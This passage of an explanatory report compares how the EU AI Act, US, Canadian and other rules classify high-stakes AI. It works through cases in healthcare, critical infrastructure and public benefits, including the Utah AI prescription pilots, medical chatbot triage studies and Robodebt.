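| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Marking the documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
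| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

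A system needs to meet only one of these conditions, and nobody then separately assesses whether it is dangerous. But the exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, a tool that looks for hiring decisions that depart from a company's past pattern could normally qualify for an exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

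Ranking job applicants, benefit claimants or patients nearly always involves evaluating them, so the profiling rule usually prevents providers from using the exceptions where they would most want to.

### Borderline cases in the draft guidelines

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 to help providers and national authorities classify systems consistently. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Some of the examples may change, because the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026).

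The closest examples on either side of the high-risk line are two systems that transcribe emergency calls. The first handles calls from people who are panicking or hard to hear, and picks out relevant keywords. The European Commission does not classify it as high-risk because it does not evaluate or classify the call. The second compares the call with past calls and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency. The Commission classifies it as high-risk, even though a person still decides what to do.

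This is a reasonable reading of the Act, whose list covers systems that "evaluate and classify" emergency calls, but it is less convincing as a guide to stakes. If the transcription tool writes "breathing" when the caller said "not breathing", the call-taker may send help too late, just as they might after a wrong alert. Both tools can mislead the call-taker at the same point in a call, although the alerting system adds a judgement that can also be wrong.

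Similarly, a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a platform that analyses the same traffic to improve its flow, without directly changing anything on the road, is not, partly because traffic can function without it. In this case the line follows a real difference in controllability, since somebody has to act on the analysis before it can cause a crash.

The draft also treats a live translation tool as high-risk when transport staff use it to communicate with drivers. A tool that converts speech can therefore be high-risk in a traffic control centre but not when an ambulance dispatcher uses it. This is because the Act covers infrastructure systems that perform a safety function, but covers emergency-call systems only if they evaluate, classify, dispatch or set priorities. Nothing suggests that misunderstanding a driver is worse than misunderstanding an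 emergency caller.

### Adding uses, and when the rules apply

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within one of the list's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging the risk. Several match those engineers use: how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether a person can override the system, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission must also consider how widely people use the system, how autonomous it is, and whether it has already caused harm.

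Other criteria are whether the people affected can opt out and whether the organisation using the system has much more power than they do. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether existing law already offers protection or compensation. These last two considerations make sense for a legislator deciding whether new rules are worth the burden they impose, but they don't help much in estimating how much damage a failure could do.

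Under Article 7(2), an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights cannot be considered easily reversible. A dosing error that left a patient drowsy for a day would count as not easily reversible, even if the patient recovered completely. The rule prevents people from dismissing injuries because they heal, but it also puts a day's drowsiness in the same category as permanent brain damage. The Act also doesn't assign weights to the eleven criteria, so two careful assessors could apply them all and disagree.

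None of the main duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, confirms both dates. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

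### What "principal basis" means in the American test

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how US federal agencies use AI but does not bind private companies. Under the memorandum, an AI use is "high-impact" when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on civil liberties, access to housing or credit, human health, and critical infrastructure.

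An agency with a high-impact use must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. If the agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the system for that purpose unless it gets a waiver.

Under the test, the decision must matter and the system's output must be a principal basis for it. If a model flags a claim for disability benefit as fraudulent and an official suspends the payment because of the flag, the flag is a principal basis for the suspension. The model's output would not be a principal basis if the model had only found the regulation that applied and the official had then read the claim and decided for themselves.

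Many cases fall between these two, such as when an official considers a model's score alongside a medical report, an interview and the claimant's tax records. The memorandum does not define "principal basis" or set a percentage threshold. It refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can presumably have more than one. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an official's signature is not enough to show that a use isn't high-impact.

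Europe's phrase "materially influence" probably covers more tools than the American "principal basis". A score that counts for a tenth of an assessment is hardly its principal basis, but it can change the outcome for anyone near the cut-off. If such a tool scored a hundred thousand claims, several thousand people could lose benefits because of it, and the American wording could still exclude it.

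OMB also lists purposes that it presumes are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and the diagnosis and treatment of patients. An agency can still conclude that its own use does not meet the definition, but it has to justify that conclusion. This is a good compromise because the list shows officials where to look first, and the definition covers uses that nobody thought to list.

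South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines the two methods more strictly. It defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in named fields, such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and lending. A system must meet both conditions, so a dangerous use in an unnamed field is not covered until the government adds the field by decree.

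Colorado's 2024 act covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. A factor can be substantial if it assists the decision and can alter the outcome, a test that is easier to meet than "principal basis". In August 2025 legislators tried to rewrite the act, failed to agree, and postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Because its terms are so contested, the act is more useful as an example of how to word a consequence test than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do.

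### Canada's four levels

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to grade systems that make or help make administrative decisions about people. The lowest level covers decisions with brief, reversible effects, and the highest covers decisions with permanent effects.

| Level | Effect on rights, health or economic interests | Reversibility and duration | Score |
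|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% |

A department's duties increase with the system's level. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, and the department needs more review and more senior approval before it starts using the system.

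Of the legal tests, this one fits the idea of stakes best, because a department has to consider whether anyone could undo the harm. But the level still depends on which harm the assessor considers. A wrongly stopped welfare payment looks like Level I or II if the assessor considers only the missed money, and Level III or above if they consider that the claimant lost their home as a result.

Departments determine a system's level by completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment rather than by choosing directly from these descriptions. This questionnaire awards points for the system's design, the data it uses, the people it affects and the kind of decision it makes. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Because the total combines different kinds of factors, a system with irreversible effects can be rated below Level IV if it scores low on the other questions.

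Safeguards can also lower a system's level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for measures such as consultation and data checks can deduct 15% from its raw score. A system with a raw score of 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Giving up that safeguard in return for the others may be reasonable for a department with limited staff. But researchers who want to compare stakes should use the raw score, because the other safeguards don't change how much harm an unchecked failure could do.

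### The hospital under the three tests

The hospital's three uses of its language model show where these methods give different results. The European rules would apply to any hospital in the EU. The American memorandum would apply if the hospital belonged to the federal Department of Veterans Affairs, but not if it were private. Canada's directive covers federal administrative decisions, not those of an ordinary provincial hospital, so the last column below shows only how the directive's level descriptions would fit. No authority has ruled on a hospital exactly like this one, so the entries are the most likely readings of the rules.

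| Use | European Union | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing notes | Usually not high-risk | Usually not high-impact | Level I or II |
| Ranking emergency patients | High-risk, as a listed use | High-impact | Level III or IV |
| Ranking routine outpatients | Not on the list, but high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-impact if staff follow the ranking | Level II or III |
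| Proposing doses | Not on the list, but high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-impact, unless doctors work out the dose independently | Level IV for insulin, Level I for a mild skin cream |

The tests differ most on routine outpatients. The European Commission treats a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment, but leaves one that schedules medical appointments off the list. A system that ranks people for a cancer clinic falls between the two. It doesn't handle emergencies, but a patient it wrongly ranks last may wait months while a tumour grows. The American and Canadian tests can take that delay into account because they start from the effect on the patient.

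Dosing produces nearly the opposite pattern. All three tests treat an insulin dose as serious, but Europe's does so only through medical-device law and the way it grades software. If a company persuaded regulators that its dosing tool was not a medical device, Annex III would not cover it. Only Canada's descriptions clearly distinguish insulin from skin cream. The others classify the task and leave the choice of drug to be considered in the risk assessment that follows.

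Transcription rates low in every column. These tests would mostly lead to the same judgement the hospital made in the insulin case, when it treated typing as clerical work. The typed summary was not supposed to decide anything, but it became the basis for a dose when a nurse copied from it.

European law partly addresses Relins and Birks's concern about where an output circulates. The European Commission classifies several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If the hospital feeds its transcribed notes straight into the model that ranks emergency patients, the transcription is part of a high-risk system, even if it would have been exempt alone. But this classification applies only to links that designers build in, so it would not cover a nurse copying a number by hand.

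### Ageing lists, self-exemption and nominal sign-off

Critics of lists object that technology changes faster than legislation, and the AI Act's history supports them. The European Parliament records that the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models and that legislators had to add one before the Act passed. In 2026 they amended the Act's list of prohibited practices to ban tools that make intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union attributed the change partly to the widespread use of such tools since the Act's adoption.

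A list can be updated. The EU did make both changes, and the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year. A list also gives a small company an answer without a team of lawyers. But the Commission's quick procedure can add new uses only within the eight existing areas, so it cannot cover a use in an area that nobody had considered. The Commission also cannot add a type of product to the product route, which grows only when legislators change the underlying safety laws or add new ones. A list backed by a consequence test, as in the American memorandum, seems the better design.

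Another objection to the European exceptions is that the provider decides whether they apply. It judges whether its own system "materially influences" a decision, even though it would save money by staying out of the category. American agencies classify their own systems too, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements.

In Europe, providers must interpret the exceptions narrowly, document their reasoning before they sell the system, and register the system in a public EU database. National authorities can demand the documents, reverse the classification, and fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to look up any exemption in the database.

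These checks should make it risky to claim a false exemption, although nobody can measure how well they work until the duties apply. They are weakest where a provider claims no exemption at all. This rule requires a provider to register only if it accepts that its system falls within a listed use and relies on an exception, so a provider that decides the use was never listed, as with the transcription tool for emergency calls, does not have to register. If that provider later added an alert for urgent calls and failed to reconsider the classification, the database would have no entry to prompt an inspector to look into it.

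Human sign-off raises a different problem, because approval can be a formality. All three governments have anticipated this to some extent. In Europe, human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, and counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. Under OMB's rules, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. In Canada, a high level requires a person to make the final decision, but this does not lower the level.

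Human sign-off can still affect how a system is classified. The European Commission exempts a system that interprets weather data so that authorities can position firefighters in advance, because it does preparatory work and because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. A system that forecasts a wildfire's path and clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though people make the final decision there too. The distinction is whether the system recommends something specific. This is sensible in principle, but a tired commander may respond to a map with one valley shaded dark red just as they would to a written recommendation to send crews there.

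In the United States, the argument is likely to move to what counts as the "principal basis" for a decision. A hospital could claim that the doctor's judgement is the principal basis for every dose and that the model only makes suggestions. How often doctors approve the suggestions will not settle this, because they *should* approve nearly all of a good model's suggestions.

The hospital could help establish whether doctors or the model decide doses by inserting twenty wrong doses among the suggestions on a training system. If the doctors approve eighteen of them, the model's output is a principal basis for the dose, regardless of the hospital's procedures. If they catch eighteen, that is some evidence that they decide, at least for errors of that kind and when they have as much time as in the test. None of the three governments requires such evidence to classify a system.

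### Why research need not follow the legal category

A legal category determines who has which duties. Lawmakers have to consider whether a small company can afford to comply, whether inspectors can enforce the rules, and whether another law already covers the same harm. These are good reasons for drawing a legal line in a particular place, but researchers deciding what to study have different ones. For example, the EU postponed its rules for AI in emergency triage by sixteen months, but this did not change the danger to patients.

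Two AI systems in water supply can have different legal classifications even if their failure would cause the same harm. The European Commission gives an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as an example of a high-risk system, but only if the national government has identified the operator as a critical entity. Two towns of the same size could therefore buy the same sensor and only one would have a high-risk system, even though a burst main would cause as much flooding in either town. A critical operator also doesn't have to reveal its status to a supplier, so an outside researcher may be unable to tell which town's system is high-risk.

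The European category for critical infrastructure also leaves out AI systems used solely for cybersecurity. The faulty CrowdStrike update showed how far a failure in a security product can spread, although it involved no such AI system. A security agent with permission to change settings across a power company's network could have similar reach. It would fall outside this category, but a researcher concerned with exposure and coupling would have good reason to rank it near the top. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which reflects the limits of the EU's powers more than the size of the harm.

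The legal category and the research criteria can also differ when a system has backups. The draft places a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the category because existing safety systems keep working independently of it. If they are independent, a failure in the tool is less serious, and the law and the research criteria match. But staff may stop inspecting a pipeline that the software reports as sound, or the operator may later install the same model in the backup. A regulator has to classify the system as its provider describes it, but researchers can check whether that description still holds after two years of use.

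Legal lists are still a useful starting point. They name specific tasks rather than whole sectors, and where they list only one of two similar uses, comparing the two can isolate small differences in a system that may change the stakes. Findings about listed uses can also help providers, who must show how they manage the risks, and authorities, who need some way to check them. A listing is a weaker reason to study a use that outside assessors already examine closely. Unlisted uses can also be worth studying, especially when nobody is legally required to look for the failure.

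## Healthcare, critical infrastructure and public services as test cases

Hospitals, power grids and welfare offices appear on nearly every official list of high-stakes settings. Each has some uses of AI that are clearly high-stakes and others that clearly are not, so the setting alone does not determine the stakes.

### The international grid for medical software

Medical regulators were grading software by its stakes well before hospitals had language models. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from an international forum of medical-device regulators, proposes a grid with four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in the medical decision.

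| Weight of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives care | III | II | I |
| Informs care | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. It is serious if treatment matters but is not normally urgent, so the user has a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. Output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, as triage does, and "informs" care if it only sets out options or gathers information. Software that reads brain scans to choose a treatment for an acute stroke is therefore in Category IV, while software that stores old blood-pressure readings for a doctor is in Category I.

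The grid's categories can be worked out by adding scores, as in the road-vehicle standard. If we number the rows and columns from 1 to 3, with 3 as the most serious, a total of 6 gives Category IV, 5 gives III, 4 gives II, and anything lower gives I. One step down in the seriousness of the condition therefore offsets one step up in the weight of the output. The sum leaves out exposure, so an app with ten users gets the same category as one with ten million.

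The columns also measure the wrong thing in some cases, because they grade the disease rather than the harm a mistake in treating it could do. IMDRF gives the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose, which it puts in Category II because diabetes is not normally time-critical. But an insulin overdose can kill within hours, as the American malpractice case showed.

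A note in the same document partly corrects this by counting a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without support from professionals. An insulin calculator that a patient uses alone at home would move up to Category III, while the hospital's dosing model would stay in Category II because a doctor considers each suggestion.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) added to the forum's grid. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: software may act without human involvement, act alone only in certain cases, act while a person watches and can stop it, or only advise. It also treats two identical products as different devices if their makers intend them for different contexts.

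Two of its recommendations are useful for measuring stakes. The first is that manufacturers should categorise software before they add safeguards. The second is that it can help to set the probability of software failure to 1 when estimating risk, because experts do not agree on how to calculate that probability. This leaves only the stakes to estimate.

Neither document is a legal classification, and both cover only software with a medical purpose. An AI scribe that only drafts notes would usually fall outside the grid, even if it records a wrong dose.

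### AI prescriptions in Utah

Doctors and patients now use AI mostly for tasks other than direct treatment. In a presentation on healthcare, Zach Boyd, director of Utah's AI policy office, listed the benefits already available: note-taking, answers to clinical questions, tailored information for patients, and help with paperwork. Utah has let companies go further by temporarily relaxing some of its own rules.

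In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-issued initial prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. The system can choose only from treatments the company has approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It offers creams and other topical drugs but no pills, and does not cover severe acne.

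Physician review loosens in three stages, according to the company's announcement as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

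To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the system and physicians, and no serious adverse events. The last two requirements are less demanding than they sound. The company already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so it can meet the agreement target without improving. And if the system seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the first 100 would be seriously harmed. With roughly 95% confidence, 500 patients without a serious event would rule out only rates above about 0.6%.

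That is weak evidence of safety for a dangerous drug, but it may be enough for acne cream. The wrong cream might irritate a patient's skin or delay the diagnosis of another condition. Patients can usually see the irritation and stop using the cream, and they can message a physician through the app. Because the harm is minor, mostly reversible, and often possible for the patient to limit, this use is fairly low-stakes, even though "AI prescribes drugs without a doctor" sounds high-stakes. This is similar to its rating on the IMDRF grid, where treating a non-serious condition is Category II.

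Most of the protection comes from the choice of drugs. Isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. If the company added it to the system's options, a single mistake could do permanent harm, even if the condition, the app and the review schedule stayed the same. With a monthly 10% sample, there would be a 90% chance that no physician looked at that prescription unless the patient reported a problem, which might happen only after the harm was done.

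The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's twelve-month agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it is not an endorsement of the system. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This makes some harms easier to repair by helping injured patients get compensation, but it does not prevent those harms. Federal law may also be an obstacle, since a state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

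An earlier Utah pilot caused more disagreement, although its task looks easier. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The state describes renewals as routine administrative work in its account of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that each refill requires a clinical reassessment of the dose, the side effects and any new drug interactions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

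The board is right that a renewal can be a medical decision even when nothing on the prescription changes. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last visit may need a lower dose of the same drug. But the argument is much stronger for a blood thinner than for a hay-fever spray, so it supports sorting renewals by drug. About three months after it began, the pilot had not yet tested the board's objection, because a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then.

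### The public and medical chatbots

Millions of people ask chatbots about their symptoms without any physician reviewing the answers. This use is high-stakes when the advice concerns how urgently to seek care. If a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack that it is probably indigestion, that person may stay at home and die, and nobody else may know the conversation took place.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial of such advice by Andrew Bean and colleagues. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. They randomly assigned some participants to one of three language models and told the rest to use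 whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| Measure | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often left out important details and that the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information. Participants also struggled to tell good advice from bad.

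The second row matters more for judging the stakes than the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%, though that fall has attracted the most attention. A person who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets to hospital. The models did poorly on the second row's measure even without a human user, so better communication alone would not have solved the problem.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which all came out in spring 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often today's chatbots mislead people. They are better evidence that a model's score on a written case can greatly overstate how well a member of the public will do when using the model.

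Later tests suggest that newer models have not removed the problem. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions. Mount Sinai researchers soon published a safety evaluation of the tool, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes as the first independent one. They collected 960 responses to 60 cases under varying conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in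 65% of non-urgent cases.

These written cases describe the problem more clearly than a frightened patient might. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) used cases that open with vague messages. In one, the first message mentions vomiting and possible food poisoning, and the patient reveals only later that they have diabetes and skipped their insulin, which suggests a life-threatening complication. On 28 July 2026, the researchers tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four such cases.

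In 9 of the 12 runs, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgency first, none of the 12 did. But the instruction didn't guarantee the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models immediately asked about long-term illness or medication. All three did better when the first message was "chest hurt", which sounds alarming.

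Hua and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and four chosen cases can't show how often patients come to harm. The models corrected most dangerous plans once the patient stated them, including in 8 of 9 runs without the instruction. The pattern still matters for controllability, because a patient who closes the app after reading the first few lines about bland food never sees the later correction.

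*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the best models now rival or exceed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks but are not ready to triage patients on their own. Its explanation is that training teaches a model to continue the text it has, but not to recognize when information is missing. This limitation matters less in tests of diagnostic skill, which usually supply the necessary facts.

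Advice on urgency is much higher-stakes than acne prescribing. The worst harm is death, and the patient is often the only person who could notice the mistake. The advice also reaches millions of users, while Nolla's first two stages cover hundreds. Yet the general chatbot, unlike the acne system, does not have to pass a staged review. IMDRF's grid would put triage for critical conditions in Category III, but the grid depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a company that offers a chatbot for general information may never have to apply it.

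In healthcare, the stakes of using AI can depend heavily on professional review. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists already catch many of one another's mistakes, and those checks also apply when a hospital adds AI. A patient who consults a chatbot alone gets medical advice without that review.

### Advice and control in critical infrastructure

Operators of power grids, water systems and factories use AI to forecast demand or the weather, to predict which equipment needs maintenance and, in a few places, to control the equipment itself. Forecasts and maintenance predictions usually leave people time to act, but direct control may not.

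Suppose a forecast of a grid's 30-gigawatt peak demand is 5% too low. The operator will be 1.5 gigawatts short, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. If the forecast is for the next day, staff have hours to compare it with actual demand and start other power stations. The mistake costs money and uses up reserves, but it causes a blackout only if several other things go wrong. A maintenance model that misses a worn bearing is more dangerous, though the bearing may show other signs of wear before it fails.

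When an AI system controls equipment directly, its mistakes can take effect before anyone has time to step in. On 28 April 2025, voltage rose on the Spanish grid, and generators disconnected to protect themselves. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused others. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about half a minute of the first large disconnections. AI had no known part in this, but the blackout shows that if an AI system mishandled voltage, the grid could collapse before a human supervisor could respond.

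Infrastructure adds coupling, in Perrow's sense, to the risks in the medical cases. A wrong dose normally harms one patient, while a wrong action on a power grid can stop trains, water pumps and hospital equipment whose owners have never used the AI system. The operator's customer list therefore understates exposure, which depends on everything connected to the grid.

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and turbines. The agencies tell operators to understand the risks of AI, check that they need it for the task, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely.

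The agencies also distinguish the layers of an industrial plant, from sensors and controllers at the bottom to business software at the top. Models that predict equipment behaviour can be useful in the lower layers, while language models are better suited to business systems. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology. Where possible, they prefer designs that send data out of the control network for analysis without giving the AI a permanent route back in. This limits the actions available to the AI, so a faulty or hijacked model can still mislead staff but can't directly operate equipment such as valves.

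The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses AI in this limited way. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, began installing a tool called Neutron Enterprise in late 2024 to help staff search the plant's large collection of technical documents. The tool does not operate the reactor. Its most likely serious failure is directing a technician to an outdated or irrelevant procedure. Because the technician can check the original document, and nuclear plants require other staff to verify important work, this is a fairly low-stakes use of AI despite the dangerous setting.

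A Japanese chemical plant has gone much further. For 35 days in early 2022, the control-systems company Yokogawa let an AI system adjust valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work best. Staff had previously worked the valves by hand because existing automatic controls had not worked well for this task. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted the system for regular use in 2023.

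This is a high-stakes use because a bad adjustment acts directly on hot, flammable material. A small error spoils some of the product, but a large one could raise the pressure enough to cause a rupture and an explosion that can't be undone. Fewer people are exposed than with a power grid, since the main danger is to workers and people nearby.

The case for direct control is that people also make mistakes, especially on long shifts. A system that controls one valve within fixed limits may be safer than one that gives bad advice to an exhausted operator who follows it without question. This is a good reason to consider a system's limits as well as its degree of autonomy. With a separate mechanism that shuts the column down whenever the pressure gets too high, the worst failure is an expensive stoppage. But if the same software sets the valves and decides when to shut down, a single fault can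 make both functions fail.

### The Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt

Public agencies now use AI to answer questions, summarise files and decide which cases deserve attention. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations by theme. Its first live use was to process more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. If the tool misses a theme, officials may get a distorted picture of public opinion. But they still have every response and can reread them before ministers change the law, so the stakes are low.

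Decisions about benefits are different because the people affected may have no other income. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud during the 2000s and 2010s. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past cases, to score applications and select some for closer review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials who reviewed the highest-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

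The financial ruin came from what the authority did after the scoring, not from the score itself. It read the law so strictly that a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a €200 contribution to the childcare costs might have to repay all of it. Some families lost their homes. Appeals offered little protection because the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

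The model was not to blame for all of this, since officials had also targeted families through investigations that did not depend on it. But the affair shows why a tool that "only selects cases for review" can be high-stakes. Most of the harm follows from selecting a family if the review regularly leads to a demand that the family cannot pay or contest.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with much simpler software. The welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match and the person supplied no further evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

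Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The calculation would treat them as having earned an undeclared A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If that income would have reduced each payment by A$450, the person would receive a demand for A$5,850 that they did not owe.

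The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to find payslips, sometimes from years before, to resolve discrepancies that staff had previously checked with employers. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people before it abandoned the method. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in 2023. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

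Robodebt did more harm than most sophisticated systems have, but a capability threshold would have missed it because its calculation was just division by 26. The stakes came from what the agency did with the result. Sophistication still affects how easily people can find a mistake. A claimant with a calculator and payslips could show what was wrong with Robodebt's average, but neither the Dutch parents nor the reviewing officials could check a score that came without reasons.

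In both countries, the affected people depended on the agency and had few practical ways to appeal. Australia later refunded most of the money, but the refunds could not undo the other harm the demands had caused. Both schemes ran for years despite complaints, so a formal appeal process is not enough to show that a system is controllable. A better measure is how long it takes an ordinary claimant to get a wrong decision suspended.

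A trial in Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, shows how an agency can limit the stakes in advance. The trial began in six states on 1 January 2026. Private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations, meet the conditions for payment. The trial excludes emergency care and services where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment.

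These limits reduce the severity of a mistake and give people more time to challenge it. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, so they gain when patients do not get the treatment. A patient may also suffer serious pain while waiting months for a nerve stimulator. The trial's stakes are lower than those of AI that withholds emergency treatment, but much higher than those of AI that sorts consultation responses.

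### How much the sector predicts

Two uses from each setting give a simple test of whether the sector settles the matter.

| Setting | Use | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Who could stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Telling the public how urgently to seek care | Death | No | Often only the patient |
| Healthcare | Prescribing acne creams | Irritated skin or a delayed diagnosis | Mostly | The patient, or a physician later |
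| Infrastructure | Controlling valves in a chemical plant | Explosion | No | An independent shutdown system |
| Infrastructure | Searching a nuclear plant's documents | A mistake in maintenance | Usually, if staff find it early | The technician or a second checker |
| Public services | Claiming back benefits | Debt, homelessness or suicide | Only the money | Officials or a court, often too late |
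| Public services | Sorting consultation responses | A distorted summary | Yes | Officials who read the responses |

A deployment's sector does not reliably show whether it is high-stakes. In healthcare, critical infrastructure and public services, the higher-stakes use differs from the lower-stakes use on every criterion, and the lower-stakes uses have more in common with one another than with the higher-stakes uses in their own sectors. A researcher who picked a healthcare deployment at random could end up studying a low-stakes one, such as a tool that recommends acne cream.

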